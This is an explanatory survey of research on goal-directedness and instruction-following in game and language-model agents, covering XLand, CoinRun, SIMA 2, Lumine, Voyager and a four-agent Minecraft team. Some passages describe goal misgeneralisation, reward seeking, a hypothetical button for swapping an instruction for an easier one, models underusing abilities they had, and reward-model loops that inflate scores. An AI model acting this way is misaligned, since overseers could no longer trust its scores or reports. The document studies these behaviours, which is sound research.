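Training never finds the perfect policy, and a method that stops within 0.01 of the best average could settle on either of these, whereas one that stops within 0.01 of the lowest possible regret cannot settle on "go right". The paper proves a general result of this kind. In its grid-world experiments, training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust, though they did not always find the best policy. The approach still needs some levels where the two goals conflict, because if the coin were always on the right, both policies would have zero regret.

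Another approach is to check goals before acting on them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce both kinds of failure, because an agent must understand its own abilities to judge a target, and it can then reject bad ones. This should help with impossible targets, but it would not have helped in *CoinRun*, where the right-hand end of the level was easy to reach.

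### Did half an hour of training reveal an ability or create one?

The XLand agent never managed to get another player onto a particular floor, even when that player was trying to stay close to the agent. Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent on an easier version of this task for 100 million steps (about 30 minutes), and it learnt to lead the other player there consistently.

They did the same with other hand-written tasks, one at a time, and compared the results with those of agents given the same amount of training from scratch. The scores below are averages, as a share of the 900 steps in an episode.

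| Agent | Share of steps with the goal satisfied |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| XLand agent after extra training on the task | 77% |

By Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task more quickly than an agent could learn it from scratch. The XLand agent probably already had the ability to lead the other player by that standard, since agents that started from scratch earned no reward on most of the tasks.

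Half an hour understates the amount of play, because the simulator runs many games at once. At 900 steps an episode, 100 million steps is about 111,000 episodes, or five months of continuous play at normal speed, which is enough time to learn something new.

The only movement the task requires is walking to a floor, which XLand agents do whenever their goal is to stand on one. The agent had not learned that the other player would follow. The extra training therefore probably linked the instruction to a skill the agent already had. Nothing suggests that the agent had been competently pursuing some other goal.

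The extra training also weakens the evidence about motivation. An agent that practises one task with one goal can earn its reward by walking to the same floor every time, whatever it is told. One could test whether it had learnt to lead other players when told to by naming a different floor or telling it to keep the other player away.

### Measuring the shortfall in language models

The block-building tests by Everitt and colleagues placed language models on a scale from random play (0) to full use of their skills (1). The formula for this score, which they call goal-directedness, is

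GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]).

Here E[R] is the model's average score on a task, E[R₀] is the average score of random choices, and E[R_c] is the score the model would get if it made full use of its capabilities c. A weak model can reach 1 on this measure by doing its best, even though a stronger model can fall well below 1.

The difficult part is E[R_c], which nobody can observe. Everitt and colleagues estimated it from tests of the separate abilities that four tasks require.

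| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Split blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
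| Combined | Do all of this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In the first task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, or 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block. Averaging nine measurements reduces this to 0.3 cm.

In an invented example, three blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm tall. When asked only to estimate block heights, the model made errors that included −0.2, −0.6 and +0.3 cm. Adding these to the true heights gives estimates of 8.8, 7.9 and 8.3 cm, so a model with this level of skill would pick the first and third blocks and build a 17.0 cm tower, when the best possible is 17.5 cm. A computer repeats this thousands of times with other errors from the same test and averages the tower heights to get the prediction. Random pairs of these blocks average 17.0 cm. If the prediction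 is 17.4 cm and the model's real towers average 17.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 17.0) / (17.4 − 17.0) = 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from early 2025 or earlier. None clearly made full use of its abilities on the first and last tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

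Several results suggest that the models were not trying hard enough:

- Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. It knew the better method and didn't use it.
- Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. A few words of encouragement cannot teach a model to measure, so any improvement must come from abilities it already had. But encouragement closed only part of the gap.
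- The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down.
- The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the drop.

One good objection to this reading is that combining skills is itself a skill, and a model that lacks it will fall short however motivated it is. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

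This objection is more serious for game agents. STEVE-1 could collect dirt and build a tower when prompted for each in turn, but not when told only to build the tower. The formula would give it a low score for goal-directedness, but the more likely cause of the failure is that it was trained on short-term goals.

A model might also not try its hardest on the separate parts. The researchers would then underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. They assume that short tasks demand less motivation than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

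Finally, a model that falls short on a task may still be strongly motivated by other goals. Developers often train language models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals very effectively. Everitt and colleagues accept this and set out to measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

### Whose goal is it?

An agent that gathers wood because a player told it to may not have gathering wood as its own goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes what designers train a system to do well from what the system itself aims at. He argues that "giving" a network a goal means reinforcing some of its behaviour, and that it isn't obvious which goal results. A system might even obey instructions very well without having goals of its own, just as a calculator does sums without having any. Alex Turner, another AI researcher,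 argues in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it, and need not be what the agent ends up seeking.

This leaves at least three views of an agent that obeys.

*Scheming AIs*, a report by Joe Carlsmith, describes a spectrum of goal-directedness. At the "clean" end, a network has a slot for a goal and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. A new instruction changes the contents of the slot but not the engine. At the "messy" end, goal-directedness is a mix of habits and impulses in which goals and abilities are hard to separate. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle, and that advanced AI systems may be too.

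**The agent has a standing goal, and obeying serves it.** It might be to satisfy instructions, to earn reward, or to achieve some proxy that correlated with reward. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers these possibilities for an imagined future AI system. He gave a 50 per cent chance that seeking reward would feature prominently among its goals, while his two colleagues gave 5 and 20 per cent. All three gave at least an 80 per cent chance to an "if-else" mixture, in which the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others.

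One view is that talk of goals only summarises behaviour. Shah and colleagues define a goal purely by behaviour, which comes close to this view. Carlsmith describes a more sceptical version, in which a network is just a policy that scores well in training and nobody should expect its behaviour elsewhere to have a consistent aim. He does not adopt this version, though he thinks the usual talk of goals may be seriously misleading. Ngo thinks behavioural definitions are too weak, because almost any behaviour maximises something, and would look at how the system reasons.

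These views often predict the same behaviour. They differ in unusual situations, such as the two below.

| What the agent is after | Reward it can see conflicts with the instruction | It can press a button that swaps its instruction for an easier one |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the current instruction names | Follows the instruction | Has no reason to press it |
| Satisfying instructions, whatever they are | Follows the instruction | Presses it |
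| Reward | Follows the reward | Presses it if easy instructions pay as well |
| A proxy | Follows the proxy | Depends on the proxy |

The sceptic makes no prediction in either case.

The sphere task is a fair test of whether an agent seeks reward, because the agent could see its reward falling as it followed the misleading partner. It kept following, which supports Turner's view and suggests that following the partner had become a proxy. But this is only one agent, and AdA, which also saw its rewards, improved at a task from one trial to the next.

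The XLand agent took up a new goal in the middle of an episode without difficulty. It would do this if the instruction set its goal, but also if it had a standing goal of satisfying instructions. Its training history counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the instruction alone sets the goal. Under self reward-play, agents received the same formulas as later agents but earned reward for satisfying a goal and then undoing it. The formula indicated which objects mattered, but what the agents did with those objects depended on their training.

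*CoinRun* raises a different difficulty for the goal slot, because the actor went through the wall to which the critic assigned the highest value. But it also counts against the sceptic, because the hypothesis that the agent's goal was to move right correctly predicted what it would do at a permeable wall, which it had never met in training. A summary of its past behaviour would have fitted "go to the wall" equally well.

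Of these views, the if-else mixture best fits the evidence from instructed agents, because they have followed instructions in some situations and habit in others. The robot model OpenVLA-OFT followed changed instructions in scenes where it had needed the instruction during training to identify the task, but hardly ever in scenes that had been enough to identify the task on their own. VPT gathered more wood when asked to, but often made a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one.

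None of these experiments gave an agent a button that changes its instruction. XLand would be a convenient place to try one, such as a floor tile that replaces the agent's goal with one it has already achieved. An agent told to hold a distant sphere could then either walk to the sphere or step on a nearby tile. The tile would have to be available in training too, because an agent that had never encountered one would have no reason to use it.

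## How well does instruction-following carry over to unseen tasks and games?

An agent that mines iron on request in one game may fail in another where iron looks different, another key swings the pickaxe, or players buy iron from a trader. Researchers call all such tests "unseen" or "zero-shot", but some differ much more than others from what the agent was trained on.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
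| The starting state | The agent plays a familiar game from a saved position that was not in its training data |
| The combination of words | It has lifted mugs and put books on a bed, and now has to put a mug on the bed |
| The wording | It trained on "lift the mug" and now receives "could you grab that cup?" |
| The game | It has to find a campfire in a game with different graphics and menus |
| The mechanics | It gets a tool that works unlike any it has used |

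In a new game, as in a familiar one, a high score can show skill without showing that the agent followed its instruction.

Most success rates in training games come from testing the agent in new starting states, which is the mildest test of generalisation. SIMA 2's 65 per cent success rate was measured from saved positions that Bolton and colleagues had kept out of training, but the menus, maps and items were the same as in training. On the LIBERO benchmark, some robot arms did very well on tests of this kind while ignoring their instructions.

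### New combinations of known words

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalization in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an agent could combine words it had learnt separately. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D room, where it practised lifting every object but putting only some of them in a particular place. When told to put the remaining objects there, it usually did, so it had learnt something general about "put" rather than a separate routine for each sentence.

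The agent had more trouble with the word "not", which it often failed to apply to new objects unless it had practised with many others. Its viewpoint also affected how well it generalised, perhaps because a moving first-person view shows each object in many positions. How well an agent combines words therefore depends on its training world as well as its network.

XLand's goals cannot directly express an order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can, because it adds operators for time, such as F ("eventually") and U ("until"), to "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a robot is in a room with coloured zones and receives the formula

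¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow).

The robot must stay out of the blue zone until it reaches the green one, and must then reach the yellow one at some point.

| Zones the robot visits, in order | Does it satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|
| Yellow, green, yellow | Yes |
| Green, blue, yellow | Yes, because blue is forbidden only until green |
| Blue, green, yellow | No, because it entered blue too early |
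| Yellow, green | No, because it never reached yellow after green |

In *DeepLTL* (2025), Jackermeier and Abate train a single policy to follow formulas not seen in training. An ordinary program converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record how much of the task the agent has done. For the formula above, the states are "looking for green", "looking for yellow", "finished" and "failed". The program then extracts a sequence of steps that leads to success, which here is to reach green while avoiding blue and then reach yellow. The policy, which has trained on many other sequences of this kind, takes this one as its goal. If a formula allows several sequences, the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value, much as the XLand agent chose between its options.

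The formulas often conflict, as XLand's goals do, so success at many of them is good evidence that the agent uses its instruction. However, the formulas are new only in how they combine familiar events. A follow-up by Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, extends the approach to worlds where several events can occur at once.

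Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, tested new combinations in *Minecraft*, giving instructions in ordinary sentences. They trained two copies of a small vision-language-action model on 429 tasks and held out 136 others, such as killing a zombie. Each copy imitated about 8.7 hours of examples, one from people and the other from programs written to do the tasks. The table gives success rates at the end of training.

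| Type of task | Programs: practised | Programs: held-out | People: practised | People: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 65% | 67% | 50% | 47% |
| Using menus | 40% | 31% | 24% | 24% |
| Combat | 86% | 62% | 64% | 35% |
| Average | 64% | 53% | 46% | 35% |

Both copies lost about 10 points on held-out tasks, mostly in combat. That drop is uncertain because there were only 13 held-out combat tasks. Even the lower figure, though, is far above the 1.3 per cent success rate of Fan and colleagues' 2022 agent when it hunted a pig after practising on cows.

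### New wording

Simulators often generate instructions from templates, which differ from the way people talk. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokra and colleagues (2020) gave an agent BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text. The agent trained only on template commands but then followed instructions in people's own words much more often than chance. SIMA 2 also relies on language pretraining when it follows instructions in French after training in English.

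More detailed wording can also help an agent with a task it usually fails. *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that ByteDance trained on the adventure game *Genshin Impact*. The agent imitated 1,731 hours of ordinary play, then 200 hours of play with instructions, then 15 hours with written reasoning. The researchers tested a version from the second stage on short and longer instructions, normally with five attempts at each task.

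| Short instruction | Success | What the longer instruction added | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect an object floating in the air | 20% | Climb the stone pillar on the right first | 100% |
| Collect an object floating on water | 0% | Switch to a character who can freeze the water | 20% |
| Collect iron ore | 40% | Hit the ore, then pick up what falls | 100% |
| Collect a chest behind a wall of wind | 40% | Gather certain items to create an air current, then go in | 80% |

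The longer instructions include steps that the short ones leave out. The agent could already climb a pillar or hit a rock, but it often failed to work out that it should. A person supplied the missing subgoals, as with STEVE-1's tower.

Lumine's success rates also include tasks it would have done without being told to. Training on 200 hours of instructed play raised its success at simple tasks by 61 per cent, to over 80 per cent, so it must have completed about half of them before it had learnt from any instructions. It had already learnt from ordinary play to pick up nearby items and fight nearby enemies. The instructed play helped most with tasks that needed more than these habits. After winning a fight, the version without this training tended to walk on, while the trained version looked round for the treasure chest it had been sent to open.

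Some instructions still had too little effect on what Lumine did. It might defeat two slimes and wander off when told to defeat three, or turn away and look for another flower when told to pick the one on the left.

In parts of *Genshin Impact* that it had never visited, Lumine was about as good as before at finding a named character, because the game displays characters' names above their heads. It did somewhat worse at collecting unfamiliar plants, which it had to approach before their names appeared. It was also less successful at fighting unfamiliar enemies, because it had not learned how they attacked.

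### SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in games they had never played

SIMA 1's developers trained extra copies of the agent, each on all but one of the environments, and tested each copy in the one left out. The copies almost always did better than a control agent that had trained in that environment but received no language. Being able to follow instructions therefore usually helped more than having trained in the game.

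In some environments, an agent that had never trained there even matched a specialist trained only in that environment. The agent without that training could go down a hill or grab an object of a given colour, since colours mean the same everywhere and most games use the left mouse button to grab. The specialist was better at interactions specific to its game.

*Goat Simulator 3* is the cleanest test because neither the newcomer nor its vision models had been trained on footage of that game, whereas the vision models had been trained on footage of some of the others. The newcomer did about as well there as the specialist. But the specialist was an easy baseline to match because the developers had few recordings of the game, and they trained only one copy for each comparison.

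Bolton and colleagues tested SIMA 2 in two held-out games, *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. *ASKA* is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. In *Minecraft*, they used 50 types of task from the MineDojo suite, each in 15 different worlds. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it. It had learnt about campfires in other games and struggled to recognise one that looked different. SIMA 2 looked around, spotted what might be a campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 1 managed only two types of task, gathering dirt and fighting spiders.

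SIMA 2 succeeded in 26 of the 50 *Minecraft* task types, but not necessarily in half of its attempts. If one success is enough for a type to count, 26 successes in 750 attempts (3.5 per cent) would produce that result. SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1, however, shows that its true success rate was above 10 per cent.

### Why the human comparison is weak

Bolton and colleagues also recruited people who had played other video games but not *ASKA* or *Minecraft*. On their first attempts, these players succeeded about 32 per cent of the time on 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19 per cent of the time on 16 *Minecraft* tasks. The researchers suggest that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

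The samples are small. If there was one attempt per task, the figures amount to 8 successes out of 25 and 3 out of 16, and each has a 95 per cent margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. When people failed, they tended to run out of time, while SIMA 2 tended to search in the wrong places, so a longer time limit would probably help people more.

Newcomers also learn a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, which is why the researchers counted only first attempts. The test therefore measures people when they are least skilled. SIMA 2's network does not change as it plays, so it might fall well behind them within half an hour. The people tested on *Minecraft* had also never played it, whereas Gemini had learnt a good deal about the game from its training data.

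### *The Gunk* and generated worlds

*ASKA* and *Minecraft* resemble SIMA 2's training games in that players gather resources, fight and build. *The Gunk* is less similar because it follows a story and the player clears slime from a planet with a hand-held suction device, which SIMA 2 had never used. SIMA 2 inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button. It also scanned objects, climbed ledges and jumped over gaps.

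SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game with a person giving it instructions throughout, and the team chose to stop there. This shows that SIMA 2 can use an unfamiliar tool when someone directs it step by step, but without a success rate it doesn't show how reliably.

Bolton and colleagues also placed SIMA 2 in realistic city and countryside scenes that Genie 3 had generated. The agent could walk to a place the user named, although it had trained only in games and research environments. This evidence too consists of examples, mainly of navigation, which is the skill most likely to carry over.

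### Three more agents in new games

*Game-TARS* (2025) presents another ByteDance agent, which trained on more than 20,000 hours of play across over 500 games. Liu and colleagues instead had a coding agent write 41 small games on Roblox. The coding agent also wrote a program to play each game using information that a player can't see, such as the exact positions of enemies. Their main agent, Script2Play, imitated these programs for 123 hours and similar ones in *Minecraft* for 27.

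| Agent | Unseen games | What it received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumine | *Wuthering Waves* | "Complete the main storyline mission" | 107 minutes for the first two missions; new players averaged 101 |
| Lumine | *Honkai: Star Rail* | The same | 7 hours to finish the first chapter and reach the second; new players averaged 4.7 |
| Game-TARS | Four browser games | Basic rules and a list of controls | Beat new players in two of the four |
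| Script2Play | Five games in Unreal Engine 5 | An instruction for the game | Average score 0.64; the best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 0.47 |

Lumine's result is remarkable for an agent trained on one game, but it is mostly evidence of playing skill rather than instruction-following. The instruction was the same throughout, and Lumine then replaced it with its own reasoning. The games also guide players with quest markers and on-screen hints. Tan and colleagues did not test whether Lumine would leave the story if a person told it to do something else. The human averages come from only five players per game, some of whom skipped the dialogue while others explored.

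For the browser games, *Game-TARS* compares the agent's best score in at least five runs with the best score among at least four people. Using the best run overstates how well an inconsistent player usually does. For example, an agent with a 30 per cent chance of an excellent run would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one excellent run in five attempts. The researchers also paused the games while the agent was thinking.

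The training method in *Game-TARS* addresses habit, an important obstacle to following instructions in new games. An agent that has pressed the space bar to jump in hundreds of games may keep pressing it when the instructions name the up arrow. The researchers therefore changed the keys at random in some recordings and described the new keys in the prompt. If X now moves the player forward, the agent can learn this only by reading the prompt.

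Liu and colleagues guarded against a different shortcut, in which a network memorises what to do in each scene, as the robot models did in LIBERO. They created pairs of tasks with identical scenes but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, so memorising the scene was not enough to do well on both. They discarded a game if a program that pursued one target often passed the test for the other.

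This makes Script2Play more likely to use its instructions elsewhere, but its scores in Unreal Engine 5 do not establish that it does, because they measure performance in each game, not how its behaviour changed with the instruction. It scored a perfect 1.0 in *Cue Chase*, where the agent has to approach and interact with objects, but 0.37 on an obstacle course. In *Scene Escape*, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

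The shooter *ViZDoom* was new to both Script2Play and Game-TARS. Game-TARS averaged a reward of 14.5 across four maps and Script2Play 12.9, compared with 11.3 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.

### When the rules or skills are new

Liu and colleagues trained versions of their agent on different types of generated game and tested them in three of the Unreal Engine games to find out which skills carried over.

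| Training games | *Monster Shoot* | *Obstacle Run3D* | *Last Stand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Running and jumping | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Shooting and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random actions) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Without practice at shooting, the agent scored nothing in *Monster Shoot*. Its instruction may have been clear, but it lacked the skill. After training on all three types of game, the agent had the skill it needed for *Last Stand* but still scored low, because it had learned from the running and jumping games to keep moving forward, which made it fall sooner. Less practice at dodging does not explain the low score, because adding shooting games also halved the share of dodging practice without lowering the score.

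Lumine had both problems. *Honkai: Star Rail* has turn-based combat, and Lumine did not recognise that some skills require selecting a target and others require confirmation with the space bar. It sometimes pressed the right keys by chance because *Genshin Impact* uses some of the same ones. It also tried to jump across gaps, as it could in *Genshin Impact*, although *Star Rail* has no jumping. In the more realistic *Black Myth: Wukong*, it could walk and fight but did not complete longer tasks, and it sometimes mistook ordinary play for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

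*NitroGen* measures how well skill transfers without instructions, because its agent cannot take any. The researchers therefore chose tasks where the opening scene shows what to do. They trained the agent on every game except one and then trained it further on the missing game, so these tests are not zero-shot. They compared the result with a network trained only on that game.

In a 3D action game with 30 hours of extra training data, the earlier experience improved success by 52 per cent at combat, 25 per cent at navigation and 5 per cent at tasks specific to the game. These are relative gains, so a 52 per cent improvement would raise a success rate of 25 per cent to 38 per cent. Combat and navigation skills carried over much better than skills specific to one game, as SIMA 1's developers had also found.

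### What the models already knew

Even if an agent's gameplay training leaves out a game, its underlying model may have learnt about that game from other data. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, whose training data included many texts and images about *Minecraft*. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge this and chose MineDojo partly to test whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. They chose *ASKA* because it was a recent game, first sold in June 2024. But SIMA 2 came out more than a year later, so Gemini's training data may also have included descriptions or pictures of *ASKA*.

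*Wuthering Waves* is a better test in this respect because it came out after the training cutoff of Lumine's base model. Its controls and combat are very similar to those of *Genshin Impact*, though, so much of what Lumine had to do was not new. Lumine even called monsters and characters in *Wuthering Waves* by names from *Genshin Impact*.

Success in *Minecraft* is poor evidence that an agent can work out an unfamiliar world from what it sees, because the agent has already read about the game. Such knowledge is still useful to players who want the agent's help. One way to separate prior knowledge from the ability to work things out would be to swap the appearance or function of familiar items, so that what the agent had read would mislead it.

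Bolton and colleagues' tests of Gemini in 2025 suggested that knowledge alone was not enough to follow instructions in a game, but newer general-purpose models do much better, at least in *Minecraft*. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time on OpenHA, a benchmark of *Minecraft* instructions, and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.3 per cent. Script2Play scored 69.6 per cent and Game-TARS 64.5. These tests differ from those for SIMA 2, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, general models no longer seem to need special training on gameplay to follow instructions in a game.

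### Practice in the new game

SIMA 2 can also improve by practising in a new game without human demonstrations. Bolton and colleagues set up a loop with three parts:

1. A Gemini model, the *task setter*, looks at the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the *reward model*, watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. It considers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

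The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process. The task setter can identify weak skills and set more tasks that exercise them.

The first experiment left out the task setter and used a fixed list of *ASKA* tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than people with hours of experience in the game. Because SIMA 2 had practised the tasks it was tested on, this shows that it can learn in a new game but doesn't show that it can follow new instructions there.

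In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, concentrating on skills that help a player progress. SIMA 2 learnt to use *ASKA*'s crafting menu, which it had struggled with before and which is unlike those in its training games. A person then guided the agent through the game with instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before practising.

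In the third experiment, which used Genie 3, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved at nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved at most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised there, so some of what it had learnt applied beyond the practice tasks.

The weakness of this method is that Gemini models do the grading and, in the full loop, set the tasks, while SIMA 2 is also built on Gemini. The task setter, agent and reward model could therefore all make the same mistake. For example, if all three mistake a water barrel for a rain collector, SIMA 2 could be given the task of going to the rain collector, walk to the barrel, and receive full marks. Each round of training would then reinforce the error while the scores rose.

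The team reduced this risk by adjusting the grading instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. But the scores for the fixed *ASKA* tasks and the Genie 3 scenes still come from the reward model that SIMA 2 was trained to score well on. This scoring also affects the comparison with experienced players, who may have lost marks for glancing around or taking a detour even when they completed the task. The shelter is better evidence, because a person gave the instructions and the game itself determines whether the agent built one.

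## Given only a final goal, which subgoals do agents set themselves?

When STEVE-1 built a tower and SIMA 2 built a shelter in *ASKA*, a person worked out the steps. An agent given only the final goal has to choose the steps itself.

### A planner and an executor

Many systems divide this work between two models. A *planner* receives the final goal and issues instructions one at a time. An *executor* carries out each instruction without needing the final goal as input.

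Bolton and colleagues paired Gemini Pro with SIMA 2 in this way. Gemini Pro reasons better than SIMA 2's small model but is slower, so it looks at the recent video only once every k steps and then sends SIMA 2 an instruction in ordinary words. It also writes a summary of events so far, which it reads the next time it runs. The executor's policy is still π(a | h, g), but g now comes from the planner, which chooses it using the recent video v, the summary m and the final goal G:

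g = planner(v, m, G).

In one demonstration, a user told the pair, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." When the user then typed "Go right", the pair went left, and when the user asked for the item with the lowest-numbered key, the pair equipped the one with the highest. SIMA 2 on its own mostly follows the latest instruction, so the planner had to remember the rule. In another demonstration, the pair played 21 questions. The user thought of an object in the scene and gave only answers such as "yes" and "no", so the pair had to decide where to explore and what to ask. These are single successes and do not show how often the pair would manage such tasks.

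Either level can fail. The table shows some invented failures by a pair that has to build a campfire from wood and stone.

| What goes wrong | Planner's instruction | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| The planner picks a useless subgoal | "Pick berries" | Picks berries |
| The planner thinks a step is finished when it isn't | "Place the campfire" | Opens the menu but has too little stone |
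| The executor lacks the skill | "Place the campfire" | Has the materials but gets lost in the menus |
| The executor follows a habit | "Gather stone" | Chops down another tree |

On video, the first and last failures both show a competent player pursuing the wrong thing, and the middle two both show a player fumbling with a menu. Researchers can use the planner's messages to distinguish the failures in each pair, but a single network that both plans and acts may leave no such record.

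Errors at the two levels also compound. Suppose a task has ten steps, the planner picks the right subgoal 95 per cent of the time, and the executor then achieves it 95 per cent of the time. If mistakes can't be corrected, the pair finishes the task with probability (0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 36 per cent. If a checker detects every failure and allows one more attempt at each step, the probability rises to about 91 per cent.

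Many designs therefore include a checker. *PokéAI* (2025) describes an agent for the adventure game *Pokémon Red* with a planner, an executor and a critic that sends the executor back if a task is unfinished. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini is told to beat the game, and it keeps a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, plus others for things such as preparation and exploration. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticises its play. The agent's exploration is not entirely spontaneous, because the list's place for exploration goals is a constant reminder to explore.

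### Voyager

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early agent that set its own tasks. It played *Minecraft* using the language model GPT-4. The prompt gave GPT-4 an overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and listed what the player was carrying, what was nearby and which tasks had succeeded or failed. GPT-4 then proposed a next task that was not too hard. In a desert, for example, collecting sand and cactus makes more sense than looking for iron.

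GPT-4 also wrote a Mineflayer program to carry out each task, and another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the program had worked. Voyager saved successful programs in a library for later use. In 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods tested. Two of those methods, which gave the model no help in choosing tasks, never made a wooden tool.

Voyager was told to explore, so its exploration does not show that an agent will explore as a means to another goal. In a second, more informative test, Wang and colleagues gave Voyager four specific goals, such as making a compass, each in a new world with an empty inventory. GPT-4 divided each goal into subgoals, and Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. AutoGPT, which also uses GPT-4 to divide goals into subgoals, failed in all 12 of its attempts.

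Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without its library of programs, so the library does not explain the difference between its results and AutoGPT's. The more likely reason is that Voyager, unlike AutoGPT, checked whether it had completed each subgoal.

When Voyager was exploring and was still stuck on a task after four versions of its program, it moved on to another task. This works well when the aim is variety, but an agent with a definite final goal often cannot skip a step.

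### Four agents and one order

To reach the Ender Dragon, the final boss of *Minecraft*, a player has to make iron tools, build a portal to an underworld called the Nether, and collect materials there for twelve Eyes of Ender. The eyes open a second portal, hidden in an underground stronghold, that leads to the End, where the dragon lives.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new world and ordered them to kill the dragon. The order allowed any means within the rules of survival mode and let the agents divide the work themselves, without assigning roles or suggesting a route. The agents also had general instructions, the same as for any other task, to check their results, build reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly.

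Each agent played by writing a short program for Mineflayer, reading the text that came back and writing the next program. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

| Time since the start | What the team did |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Began to discuss roles |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | Lit the portal to the Nether |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | Calculated where the stronghold was |
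| 13 hours 17 minutes | Opened the portal to the End |
| About 21 hours | Worked out why the dragon kept recovering |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | Killed the dragon |

The agents worked out their roles in the game's chat. First janesick proposed a division of labour, and within a minute auratian suggested a different one. The third agent, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!" and went scouting for food, beds and flint. The fourth, bulicame, went underground for diamonds, while janesick made iron tools and auratian prepared the portal. Later, janesick found the fortress in the Nether where the team could get blaze powder, an ingredient of the eyes.

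The team also developed its own methods. Endermen, the monsters that drop the other ingredient, teleport towards anyone who looks at them but are too tall to fit under a two-block ceiling. Three of the agents built low shelters and let the Endermen come to them.

To find the stronghold, a player throws an Eye of Ender, which flies towards it. One throw gives a direction but not a distance, so janesick threw eyes from two places and recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds. One throw started at map position (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946), so the stronghold had to be near the line

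(17.5 + 0.324t, −164.5 − 0.946t),

where t is the distance from the throw in metres. The other throw gave a second line. The two cross at t ≈ 1,280, at about (432, −1376), which was 43 metres from the portal room.

The agents nearly lost all twelve eyes on the way there when auratian drowned carrying them. It and janesick told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

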